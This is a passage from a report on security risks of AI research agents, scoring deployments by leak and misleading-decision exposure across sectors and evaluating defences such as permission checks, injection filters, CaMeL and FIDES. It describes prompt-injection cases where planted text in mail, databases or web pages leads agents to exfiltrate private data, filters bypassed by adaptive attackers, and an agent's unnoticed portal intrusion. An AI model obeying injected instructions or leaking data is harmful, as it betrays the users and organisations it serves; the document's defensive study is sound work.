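An agent can leak private data only if it has access to that data and a way to send it out. An outsider can use an agent to cause a bad decision only if they can write some of its sources and a reader will act on its report. The two factors in each pair multiply, so the danger is close to zero if either factor is. Poor detection makes both dangers worse because leaks can continue and bad decisions can go uncorrected.

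The table applies this to three agents. The scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous. They are rough judgements that show how the factors combine.

| | Low: compares office vacuum cleaners, reads only public pages | Medium: summarises patient records in a hospital, no web access | High: examines a takeover target, reads mail, files and the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data | 1: only the question | 5: diagnoses and treatments | 5: the target's name, the offer price, contracts |
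| Sources outsiders can write | 5: all of them | 2: referral letters, messages from patients | 4: mail, the target's documents, web pages |
| Routes out | 5: searches and page visits | 2: answers to staff, the AI provider | 5: searches, page visits and a widely shared report |
| Cost of acting on a wrong report | 2: a poor purchase | 5: the wrong treatment | 5: a signed contract |
| Chance of detection | Fair: staff use the product | Fair for errors, low for leaks | Low: few people may know about the deal |
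| Leak (data × routes) | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Misled decision (outside sources × cost) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Adding the first four scores would give totals of 13, 14 and 19, making the takeover agent look only somewhat riskier than the hospital's. Multiplying the two factors in each pair shows a much larger gap because the takeover agent scores high on both. The order would also stay the same if some scores were different. For example, giving the hospital's outside sources a 3 would raise its score for a misled decision to 15, still below the takeover agent's 20.

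The vacuum cleaner agent has no confidential files to lose, although its searches reveal what the office wants to buy. Its report can still be wrong. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested had no private data either, yet an invented buying criterion could change their top recommendation. The vacuum cleaner agent belongs in the low column only because a bad choice would do little harm. If a health ministry used the same agent to choose ventilators, the harm rating would rise to 5 and the score for a misled decision to 25, the highest possible.

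The hospital agent can't send a patient's record to a stranger's website or read a planted web page, so a leak is more likely to come from an insider. A nurse might ask about one patient and receive details about another, or an employee might look up a neighbour. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 19 percent of health-care breaches to people inside the organisation, and staff mistakes have been among the industry's leading causes since Verizon began keeping track. A wrong summary may be more dangerous than a leak. If the agent leaves out an allergy, a doctor covering the night shift may not know the patient well enough to notice.

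The deal team's agent is exposed through every route in this comparison. The target company writes many of the documents and has a reason to look healthy. Rivals and investors write web pages about it, and anyone can send the team an e-mail. Even without an attacker, the agent may disclose the deal by searching for both companies' names with a word such as "antitrust". An injected instruction could make it send out the offer price. If it misses a lawsuit, the buyer may not find out until after signing.

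Secrecy also makes the takeover harder to check. The team can show the report to only a few colleagues, and if the target's share price rises before the announcement, a leak is just one possible explanation.

Changing one setting can move an agent between columns. If the hospital switched on web search, the agent's outside sources might rise from 2 to 4 and its routes out from 2 to 5. Its scores would then be 25 and 20, the same as the takeover agent's, even though the hospital's patients, staff and model had not changed. A hospital that assessed the risk when it bought the agent would have to reassess it before changing that setting.

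### Who watches and what leaks

The people who could learn something from an agent's traffic differ between deployments. Jeong and colleagues, who tested what a network operator can infer from the websites an agent visits, describe four settings in which people run agents on their own machines:

- **Personal.** Someone researches health or money matters at home. The internet provider can infer the subject, which could lead to targeted advertising, discrimination or phishing.
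- **Academic.** Students and staff reveal their health, their politics or unpublished work. Competing researchers would have a use for the last of these.
- **Industrial.** Employees study competitors, plan products or handle legal files and patient records. The observers could be competitors, internet providers or the company's own IT staff. A start-up might reveal whom it hopes to get money from.
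- **State.** A government that monitors domestic traffic could identify activists or people in vulnerable communities.

In the state setting, the government is the observer, so the danger falls on citizens who use agents rather than on officials. A journalist in such a country might be safer with a cloud agent, because an observer on the local network can't see which websites it visits. The four settings are illustrations, and Jeong and colleagues did not measure whether agents leak more in one than in another.

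Lahjouji and Colaco divide deployments by the data an agent works with. The table summarises their five domains.

| Domain | Main data | Typical privacy failure | Hardest part to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business analytics | Company databases | The user sees too many records, or infers a secret from combined tables | Combinations of queries that are each allowed |
| Personal assistants | Mail, files and memory | The agent shares something in the wrong context | Information that carries over between sessions |
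| Scientific and institutional research | Data files and program code | Raw records appear in intermediate steps, or someone reconstructs them from totals | Steps that the user never sees |
| Smart buildings | Sensor readings | The agent infers where someone is, without consent | Combinations of harmless readings |
| Compliance | Databases and company policies | The agent uses data for a purpose nobody agreed to | The agent's own broad access |

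A compliance agent that checks for privacy problems can become one of a company's largest privacy problems itself, because it needs access to most of the data to find out where the company keeps sensitive information.

The survey's domains cover only privacy failures, not other errors such as a report that reaches the wrong conclusion. Lahjouji and Colaco derived the domains from existing research and didn't measure how often each failure occurs. An agent can also belong to several domains. The takeover agent reads mail like a personal assistant, analyses spreadsheets like a research agent, and may query the buyer's sales database. It can have the problems of all three domains, and others that arise when it moves data between domains.

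### Health care and academic research

Hospitals and universities hold personal data that people shared for a limited purpose. A doctor might ask an agent with access to a patient's record to search the web for treatments for a rare disease. The most likely privacy failure is that the agent includes too much detail in its search. The diagnosis, age and home town may be enough to identify the patient, even without a name.

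Such a search could breach medical confidentiality and, in the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. HIPAA generally requires a hospital to notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. But the leaking search would probably look like normal research, so the hospital might never discover the leak or notify the patients.

According to Baker Donelson, health-care breaches cost an average of $6.64 million, compared with $4.99 million across all industries, and health care has had the highest average for 13 years in a row. These figures support a high score for sensitivity, but they cover only the cost to organisations and don't measure harm to patients.

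The supplement test by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov comes closest to a study of a medical research agent. False evidence planted in forum text got a nonexistent compound into some of the agent's reports. A doctor would probably spot an unknown compound sooner than a member of the public, but might not notice a false claim about a real drug's side effects.

In a university, a sociologist might ask an agent to compare interview transcripts with published studies. The most likely failure is a false or misread reference, which other researchers may repeat. The agent could also include a striking detail from an interview in a search. That would break the confidentiality promised in the participant's consent form, and possibly the conditions set by the ethics board that approved the study. Removing names from the finished paper would not help, because the search would already have disclosed the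 detail.

Universities may also attract attackers interested in espionage. Verizon attributes an espionage motive to 21 percent of breaches in education, compared with 3 percent in finance and 2 percent in health care. The education figure suggests that unpublished results can be worth stealing even if they can't be sold the way credit card numbers are, but it includes schools and covers breaches of every kind, so it doesn't show that spies are attacking research agents.

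### Law, finance and mergers

A lawyer preparing for trial might ask an agent to compare an expert witness's earlier statements with the case file. The other side may have written much of that file, because parties to a lawsuit often have to give each other documents. An opponent could therefore plant instructions or misleading evidence in those documents, without having to get a web page into the agent's search results. This is probably rare because a lawyer caught doing it would risk severe punishment, but a party might do it without telling its lawyer.

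Invented or misquoted legal authorities are a more likely problem, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, although a chat model rather than a research agent produced those citations. In litigation, the opponent's lawyers have a strong reason to check each citation and can catch errors that the lawyer's own colleagues missed, but by then the false citation has already reached the court.

A leak from a lawyer's research agent may go unreported because nobody has a strong reason to report it. If the agent searched for a weakness in the client's case, the search company would receive the query and the lawyer might never know. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of client information. A lawyer who gave the agent access to the firm's entire file store to answer a question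 about one witness might struggle to show that they had made such efforts. A disclosure can also lead to a dispute over whether documents are still privileged, meaning that the other side can't demand them.

In finance, the subject of the research can itself be confidential. The takeover agent is most likely to fail by revealing, through its searches, which company the client wants to buy. Removing internal figures from the queries may not prevent this, because a deal team can't investigate a target without searching for it. The privacy training that Gurung and colleagues tested also hid such figures much better than it hid the subject of the research.

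A leak would usually breach the confidentiality agreement the parties sign before exchanging documents. If the target's shares trade on an exchange, the leak may also fall under laws such as the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which forbids the unlawful disclosure of inside information, meaning non-public facts that would probably move the share price.

An analyst who uses an agent to summarise published company accounts faces much less risk than the deal team. The accounts are already public, auditors have examined many of them, and the agent doesn't need access to the bank's mailboxes. A single risk rating for "finance" would therefore be wrong for at least one of them, even though they may work on the same floor.

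### Procurement and government

In procurement, the people who write the sources often want to win the contract. For the purchasing manager in the supplier review, the most likely failure is a report that favours one supplier because of planted or one-sided material. The invented criterion of Luo and colleagues and the televised test with a fictitious fitness tracker both show that planted pages can change a recommendation. Neither involved an industrial purchase, where buyers may ask for samples and visit the factory. These checks make fraud harder, but they cover only shortlisted suppliers, so an honest supplier that the agent ranked too low may never get a visit.

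A purchasing department holds confidential prices from competing suppliers, so a leak could breach the firm's agreements with several companies at once. It could also weaken the firm's legal position, because in the United States and the European Union, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A public authority must also treat bidders equally, and it would break that duty if its agent revealed one bidder's price to another.

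Government departments are exposed because they invite outsiders to write some of the sources their agents read. Suppose an official asks an agent to summarise the evidence on a proposed limit for a chemical, using draft rules, public consultation responses and the web. Manufacturers and campaigners may legitimately submit hundreds of documents. The most likely failure is a summary that repeats one side's claims as established fact, or cites nonexistent references in support of a policy.

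Classified work involves more sensitive data, and errors in it are less likely to be detected. The nearest documented case is a report on Australian welfare compliance that Deloitte delivered to a government department in 2025. The report contained invented references, and Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a tool chain based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for part of the work. Academics found the errors because they could read the report. Outsiders could not have checked a secret briefing in the same way.

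A government agency's legal duties depend on the material it handles. A leak of a classified draft could be a crime under secrecy laws. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies disclose records about individuals. Market-sensitive plans, such as a tax change, may fall under separate rules.

Some public bodies may also be poorly prepared to notice a problem. A survey in Smart Industry's *AI ‘governance gap’ persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise* scored organisations on how well they manage their use of AI. Defence contractors scored lowest, followed closely by education and the US federal government, while energy companies and utilities scored highest. Only 9 percent of organisations reached the advanced level. These scores are indirect evidence about detection, because an organisation could score well even if nobody reads its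 agents' logs.

### Personal use

A person who has lost a job might connect their mailbox to an agent and ask it to compare debt advisers. The mailbox may contain bank statements, medical appointments, password resets and family arguments. Few employees have access at work to such varied records about one person.

In personal use, the most likely failure is a recommendation that a company has paid for or planted, since many firms compete for these customers and people discuss those firms on public forums. The most damaging failure is a leak from the user's mailbox. The evidence for such leaks is also strongest for personal mail accounts, since Radware demonstrated both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent with a connected Gmail account.

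Agents that adapt to their user can make a leak worse. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that build a lasting profile from what a user says and does. Such an agent could infer money worries from a series of questions, even if the user never mentioned debt. A thief who obtained the profile could learn about those worries without reading through the user's mail, and the user might not know that the profile included them.

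People who use an agent for themselves are usually free to disclose their own secrets, but their mail also contains other people's. The European Union's data protection law doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so someone whose agent exposes a friend's illness may betray the friend's trust without violating that law. The AI provider still has legal duties, and so does the user if the mailbox contains confidential work.

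The boundary between personal and company use is often unclear. Verizon found that 67 percent of users who accessed AI services on company devices did so through non-company accounts. An employee might ask a private agent about a client contract, with a personal mailbox connected and none of the employer's safeguards in place. The employer would still be responsible to the client.

A private user also has no security department, and often nobody else to check the agent's output. If the agent recommends a debt adviser who turns out to be bad, the user may blame the adviser rather than the agent. This makes personal use more exposed than its small scale suggests, although each failure affects fewer people than a leak from a hospital or a bank.

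### Comparing the seven tasks

All seven tasks use the open web, so each has routes for sending data out. The table lists them from most to least exposed and compares them on the other four factors.

| Task | Sensitivity of the data | Sources outsiders can write | Cost of a wrong report | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers: examine a target | High | High | High | Low |
| Law: check an expert witness | High | High | High | High for false citations, low for leaks |
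| Health care: find a treatment | High | Medium | High | Medium for errors, low for leaks |
| Government: summarise evidence for a rule | Medium, or high if classified | High | High | Medium, or low if classified |
| Personal use: choose a debt adviser | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Procurement: assess a supplier | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Academic research: relate interviews to the literature | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

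The top and bottom of this order are more certain than the middle. A reader who cares most about bodily harm could put health care first, and one who worries about sellers could move procurement above personal use. The order also depends on the task. A university team with patients' genetic data has exposure closer to the hospital's than to the sociologist's, and a lawyer who only reads published judgments is safer than most people in the table.

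### What the order rests on

This ranking comes from reasoning about how agents fail, supported by tests of individual failures. Incident records don't provide a better ranking because no available source compares the number of research-agent incidents in each sector with the number of agents in use there.

Comparing deployments by sector would require incident records that include both the sector and how the agent failed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recording the right details. It contains 487 public reports about AI agents and similar systems, and covers how each failure happened and whether anyone suffered harm. But sector is not one of its main fields, and the reports rarely include enough detail to show whether people could undo the damage. The older AIAAIC database records the sector, but Kumar and colleagues found that its main fields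 don't explicitly cover how an agent failed.

The registry's numbers also depend heavily on who publishes. In 336 of its records, a generative AI system acted by itself, and 24 percent of these involved real harm. The share rose to 31 percent when Kumar and colleagues left out the largest source, the security blog Embrace The Red. The blog mostly reports demonstrations, so a researcher who finds more flaws before criminals do can make agents look less harmful. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate risk. Their warning is somewhat more credible because their employer sells security products for agents and would benefit if the risk looked higher.

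General breach statistics don't show which deployments are most exposed. Verizon counted 2,713 confirmed breaches in manufacturing, 1,438 in health care, 1,300 in finance and 1,252 in education. These figures cover every kind of breach and don't account for the number of organisations in each industry. Verizon also warns that reporting rules can distort comparisons. In health care, 96 percent of the recorded security incidents were confirmed breaches, but in finance only 34 percent were. This is probably because the two industries face different attacks and report different kinds of incident, not because hospitals are almost three times worse at protecting data once an attack begins.

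*Healthcare AI Agent Security Crisis* (2026), based on a survey by the software vendor Gravitee, reports that 92.7 percent of health-care organisations had an agent security incident, compared with 88 percent of all organisations. The overall figure includes suspected incidents, and nearly all respondents answered yes, so the question does little to distinguish sectors. If 100 of the 900 respondents worked in health care, chance alone could explain the difference.

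Company reports are incomplete as well. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. The disclosures omitted 68 percent of the incidents from 2022 and still omitted 26 percent of those from the first half of 2026. Eight companies accounted for 87 percent of the incidents that did appear, so the disclosures describe a few large firms much better than whole industries.

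*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studied how companies' annual reports discuss AI, found the most mentions in finance. But finance also supplied 461 of the 1,362 companies, and 292 of those were investment funds, not operating businesses. The study concludes that annual reports are useful for tracking what companies disclose about AI risk, but may not work for counting incidents.

Research also covers some kinds of attack more than others. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues analysed, 17 concern false evidence or conclusions and 12 concern attempts to promote a product or raise its ranking. Only four concern confidentiality: Agent-Fence, MosaicLeaks, the network study by Jeong and colleagues, and the comparison of 28 models by Rall and colleagues. The leak scores in the comparison of three agents are therefore based on few experiments, none of them conducted in a hospital, law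 firm or bank.

There are more studies of misleading evidence, but none of the 34 planted a page on the real web, waited for a commercial research product to find it and measured whether the final recommendation changed. Luo and colleagues point out that planting such a page could mislead real users. A firm could run a safer version by adding marked test documents to a closed file store and asking its own agent about them. This would show whether the agent relies on a planted document in the kind of work the firm does, but not how easily an outsider can reach the agent through a search engine.

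## What defences protect and what they cost

Strangers will always be able to write web pages and e-mails that a company's agent will read. The company can reduce the risk by deciding what the agent may open, what outside text may influence, where the agent may send requests and who checks its work. Most of these controls make the agent slower or less useful, and none protects against every failure.

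### Limiting what the agent can open and do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. To find out whether the valve maker is sound, the agent in the supplier review has to read the correspondence with the firm, but it doesn't need the spreadsheet with the price ceiling. If the agent can't open the spreadsheet, no e-mail or web page can make it reveal the ceiling, however persuasive the text and whichever model the agent runs on.

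Narrow access protects only the files that the task doesn't require. If the agent needs the specification, it can still put the name of the unannounced machine into a search. Narrow access can also shut the agent out of files it needs, because people often don't know beforehand which ones will matter. An agent that can read only the purchasing folder would miss a colleague's complaint about a late sample if the complaint is in the quality department's folder.

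Removing tools that a task doesn't need can also reduce successful attacks. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) ran a known type of injection attack in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The attack succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, and 20 times when a language model first removed the tools that each task didn't seem to need. Removing tools can't help against an attack that uses a tool the task requires, such as the one for sending mail.

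Strict rules about tool use protect fairly well even against an attacker who keeps trying. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who could see only whether each attempt worked and had a few rounds to improve the attack. Against an agent using GPT-4o-mini, this attacker succeeded in 52.4 percent of cases without a defence and in 7.7 percent when a system called Progent restricted the agent's tool calls. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, by up to 7 percentage points.

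### Checking permissions before retrieval

Many company agents search a store of documents that belong to different departments. The search ranks documents by how well they match the question, not by whether the person asking is entitled to read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as a formula. Here *q* is the question, *u* the user, *d* a document, *θ* the lowest acceptable relevance and *P* the permission rule:

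Documents returned = every *d* for which relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

An ordinary search finds relevant passages without checking whether the user is allowed to read them. Arceo and Narsing tested the effect of adding a permission check, using 300 documents from three invented departments and 300 queries in which a member of one department asked for another's material. Without the check, 98 to 100 percent of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage, a rate to be expected because every query asked for forbidden material. With the check, none did. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the language model took several seconds to answer.

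In another test, 90 queries contained injected instructions. Between 62 and 80 percent of them returned forbidden passages without the check, and none did with it. The check runs before the model receives any text, so influencing the model does not bypass it.

A company also has to check permissions during the search. If a program removes forbidden documents only after the search has fetched the 25 best matches, there may be nothing left when most documents belong to other departments. In one test, filtering after the search leaked nothing and found all the relevant passages in a store of 100. In a store of 50,000, it found only 0.2 percent of them, which made the agent useless. Databases that apply permissions while they search avoid this problem.

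Both researchers work for Red Hat, and they used artificial data to test open-source software that they help develop. The result is still easy to believe, since the check is an ordinary program that follows a fixed rule. The check's weakness is that its rule also lets an agent read any file that someone has shared too widely by mistake.

### Separate identities for agents

Arceo and Narsing point out that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. If such an agent's account has broad access, a junior employee could ask it a question and receive a document meant for directors. Having the agent use the employee's account avoids this, but brings back the problem of inherited access.

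A safer arrangement is to give the agent its own identity and let it open a file only if the user, the agent and the current task all have permission. Security staff can then tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent opened a file, and they can switch off the agent without locking the employee out.

Official bodies have started to treat this as a separate problem. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked companies for information about securing agents and began work on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, includes identity and privilege abuse among its ten main risks for agentic applications. The list reflects expert judgement, so it is a better guide to practitioners' concerns than to how well each remedy works.

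### Screening for hostile text

A company can also scan what the agent reads and remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. Such filters are easy to add to an existing product and often score well in tests with a fixed set of attacks. Ma and colleagues compared these scores with results against their adaptive attacker. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded against three filters and DRIFT, which also restricts the agent's actions.

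| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A buyer who saw only the fixed test would choose PIGuard and expect complete protection. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which reduced the number of tasks it completed by a quarter to a half even when there was no attack.

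A low attack success rate may not be due to the filter. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases with no defence, so any filter would have looked excellent. Some of the researchers behind this comparison also developed ROPE, one of the ten defences they tested, which is a reason for some caution about ROPE's good results, but not about the weaknesses they found in other filters.

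How precisely the user states the task also affects how often attacks succeed. "Change my address to this one" leaves the agent little to decide, whereas "do everything on my to-do list" lets the list determine what the agent does. Against PIGuard, the adapting attacker succeeded in 17.3 percent of precisely stated tasks and 54.2 percent of the most open ones. Research requests usually resemble the open tasks, since the user wants the agent to work out what to look for. However, the tests involved actions such as payments, so these rates may not apply to reports.

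Filters can also screen users' requests. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that compares each request and each final answer with a description of the agent's purpose. It wrongly approved 4.7 percent of the test cases it should have blocked, compared with 25.0 percent for a general-purpose guardrail. The tests did not cover instructions hidden in outside content, and the system doesn't inspect what the agent does between the request and the answer, which is when a research agent leaks information. A research agent's purpose is also harder to define than a ride-booking assistant's.

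Of the 14 studies in Luo and colleagues' survey that tested a defence, eight used prompts or looked for suspicious features in the text. Almost none tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and tried to get around it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

A more reliable approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead a model and to limit the consequences. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. The first receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads outside text but has no tools.

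Suppose the purchasing manager asks the agent to find the delivery date in the valve maker's latest e-mail and send it to the committee. The planning model writes a program that opens the e-mail, has the reading model extract the date, and sends the date to the committee. If the e-mail also contains an instruction to send the price ceiling to a stranger, that instruction never reaches the planning model, and the program has no step for it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can change only the value that the reading model returns. The valve maker could therefore still supply a false date.

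CaMeL also records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against rules, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and warning prompts, because CaMeL has to write a program, run it, correct errors and query a second model about untrusted text.

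CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, all protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked the second agent to get data about job applicants from a database and the third to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider.

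The database agent and the coordinator behaved correctly because their planning models never received the instruction. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, planned an extra step and e-mailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. Research agents that split work among sub-agents could have the same weakness.

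The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests with several cooperating agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when CaMeL protected each agent separately and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that a standard test can easily miss this flaw, which the researchers exposed with an attack designed for it. They had switched off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so the attack tested only its protection of the plan. One of them also helped create CaMeL, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival.

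### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes but attaches labels to everything it reads. One label lists who may read a piece of information, and another shows who could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces, the labels combine as well:

- Permitted readers of the result = people who may read both pieces
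- Possible writers of the result = people who could have written either piece

If the manager, a lawyer and an accountant may read the draft contract, and the manager, the lawyer and an engineer may read the complaint about the late sample, only the manager and the lawyer may read a summary of both. If the valve maker wrote part of the material, the summary also counts as partly the valve maker's work.

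Before each tool call, a program checks two rules. The agent may take an important action only if no untrusted content influenced the decision, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The program doesn't use a model to check these rules, so an attacker can't change the result with persuasive text.

If the planning model read an untrusted e-mail directly, FIDES would block most of its later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can also send an isolated second model a question with a restricted set of answers, such as whether the e-mail proposes a meeting. A yes or no conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

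With the rules switched on, no real injection succeeded in AgentDojo. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the two rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the two rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

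With FIDES, strict rules limit the agent less in three of the four settings, but a company would still lose much of what the agent can do. A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing what future attacks will use, and one wrong label could let an attack through. Costa and colleagues also excluded some attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, including ones that altered a text without changing the agent's actions. That is reasonable for an agent that books travel, but someone attacking a research agent may only want to alter a text.

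AgentDojo has its own flaws. In one example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the agent has to pay a bill, but the attack text replaces the bill's details. No agent could complete that task, however good its defence, so AgentDojo's results may understate how well agents work during an attack.

### Why the direction of research stays exposed

CaMeL and FIDES work best when someone can decide the important steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, a finished report goes to the purchasing committee regardless of what the valve maker's website contains, so the system can refuse to send it anywhere else.

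The agent has to base its next search on what it has just read. A plan written beforehand could include a search for recalls, but not for a problem that nobody had thought of. Fixing every search in advance would stop outsiders from steering the agent, but it would also prevent most of the research.

Restricted answers help only a little. The agent can safely ask whether a page mentions an insolvency, but only if it already knows to look for one. The share of tasks that Costa and colleagues classified as depending on what the agent reads along the way ranged from 5 percent for office tasks to 44 percent for banking tasks. Nearly all open-ended research is of this kind. Luo and colleagues therefore conclude that these systems can protect actions such as sending a report, but not the direction of the research.

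Planted evidence requires other defences, such as prompts to verify sources or labels on claims that come from a single site, and these have their own drawbacks. Some methods answer the question separately from each source and then combine the answers, so that a few bad pages can't determine the result. These methods rely on most of the sources being trustworthy, which may not be the case when the agent is researching an obscure supplier.

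FIDES stops the agent from copying a private figure into a search, but an observer may still learn something private from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because preventing such leaks completely would be too restrictive. A research agent, for example, could no longer search the web after opening a private file.

### Controlling where data can go

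Egress control limits where an agent may send requests or data. The obvious version is a list of approved websites. Such a list would have blocked ShadowLeak's request to an unknown server, but it would also keep the agent away from useful sites missing from the list. It can also fail to stop an attack, as in EchoLeak, where an approved Microsoft service passed a request on to the attacker.

Another version lets the agent read stored copies of web pages. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, mainly for a small number of people at high risk of attack. It limits browsing to cached pages, so ChatGPT doesn't send live requests to outside websites and an attacker's server has nothing to record. It also switches off some features for which OpenAI can't guarantee the safety of the data. A stored page can still contain a hidden instruction or a false claim, and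 it may be out of date.

#### A research agent in three parts

A company that needs both private files and the open web can divide the work among three processes that don't share access. In the supplier review, a file reader without web access opens the mail and documents, makes notes and proposes searches. The purchasing manager removes the name of the unannounced machine from one search and approves the rest. A web searcher without access to the files runs the approved searches and saves the pages. A report writer without network access then receives the notes and saved pages.

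| Process | What it can read | What it can send | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Mail and selected files | Notes to the report writer, proposed searches to the manager | Private facts in a search that the manager approves |
| Web searcher | Approved searches and web pages | Searches and page requests | The subject of the research |
| Report writer | Notes and saved pages | A plain-text report to the manager | Private facts that readers of the report shouldn't see |

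Hidden text on the valve maker's website can take over the web searcher, but the web searcher doesn't have the price ceiling. The same text can later reach the report writer, which may have the ceiling in its notes but can't contact anyone. The report has to be plain text because an image or other item that loads automatically when someone opens the report could send data out.

The proposed searches are the weakest point. Anyone can e-mail the manager, so an outsider's instruction could reach the file reader and make it hide information in a proposed search. Removing names that appear in internal documents from the searches would help, but a number could still get through disguised as something harmless.

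The company could go further and let the file reader choose only from 32 prepared searches, which would reduce leaks but not rule them out. One choice conveys at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Two choices allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, enough in principle to identify a price ceiling that could be any of 1,000 amounts. ZombieAgent leaked data in much the same way, through the choice of prepared web addresses. To exploit the prepared searches, the attacker would also have to see them or run websites that they lead to, so the attack is much harder than ShadowLeak.

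If the manager writes the searches before the file reader opens anything, the searches can't contain facts that the file reader found. But the agent also can't search for something it discovers in the files, such as the part number of the faulty sample. The manager can still accidentally put a secret it already has into a search.

If one provider runs all three processes, it receives all the material. Planted evidence also passes through the whole system, because the web searcher is supposed to collect what people have published and the report writer is supposed to use it.

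The main drawback is delay. The report writer can compare a recalled batch with the firm's own orders without going online, but it has to ask the manager if it needs another search. A task that now takes 20 minutes could take an afternoon if the manager is in meetings. This may be acceptable for a takeover or a major contract, but few people would put up with it for routine questions.

### Approval prompts

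Approval prompts can stop an action before it does harm, but people can't give each one much attention. If a person spent ten seconds approving each of the 80 or so searches in a typical task, one task would take 13 minutes, and 10,000 tasks a month would occupy about 14 full-time employees. Most people would soon start clicking "yes" automatically, a habit that Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

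Approving the planned searches as one list makes more sense than approving them one by one, because it saves time and lets the person see what the searches reveal together. The company can then reserve individual prompts for rare and serious actions, such as sending a message, logging in or changing a record.

An approval prompt should show the exact recipient and data, taken from the software that will carry out the action. The agent's own explanation is not enough, as the tests with forged facts showed. Even a clear prompt depends on the reader's knowledge. A manager may recognise the name of a secret machine but miss a price disguised in a web address.

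### Logs

A log doesn't prevent a leak, but without one a company may never find out what the agent disclosed. The log should record the user's request, the files the agent opened, every search and web address, each approval and the model version. It should also include copies of the web pages, because their owners can change them later. For a cloud agent, the company depends on the provider for most of these records.

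Logs are useful only if a person or program examines them. OpenAI had records of its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal but overlooked them for weeks. While an agent is still working, an automatic monitor can look for warning signs such as a series of requests to an unfamiliar site or a search that contains a marked test fact.

A full log is also a security risk. It gathers private questions, extracts from files and search histories in one place, so a thief who obtained it wouldn't need to attack the agent. A company has to restrict access to the log and delete old entries. Deleting them early protects privacy but makes it harder to investigate leaks, some of which are discovered only after months.

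### Why reviewers miss false reports

Human reviewers are good at catching errors that look wrong, such as an impossible date or a court judgment that a lawyer has never heard of. A report based on planted evidence may have no such errors. It can be clearly written, correctly cited and mostly true.

If a report has 60 citations and one leads to a planted page, a reviewer who checks six at random has a 10 percent chance of checking that one. Even then, the citation would pass, because the planted page contains the claim.

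Reviewers can do better by starting with the recommendation and asking which two or three claims would change it if they were false. They can then look for evidence that the valve maker and its rivals couldn't have written, such as audited accounts, an account from a customer the reviewers choose, or a test of a sample. They should also question any unfamiliar measure. This takes longer than checking a few links, so it is only worthwhile for decisions that would be expensive to reverse.

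To do any of this, the purchasing committee would need the original question and the main sources as well as the summary. The company could also ask someone who hasn't read the report to list the criteria they would use. If the report relies on a criterion that this person didn't list, the committee should find out whether it is a real discovery or was planted.

### Can anyone prevent prompt injection?

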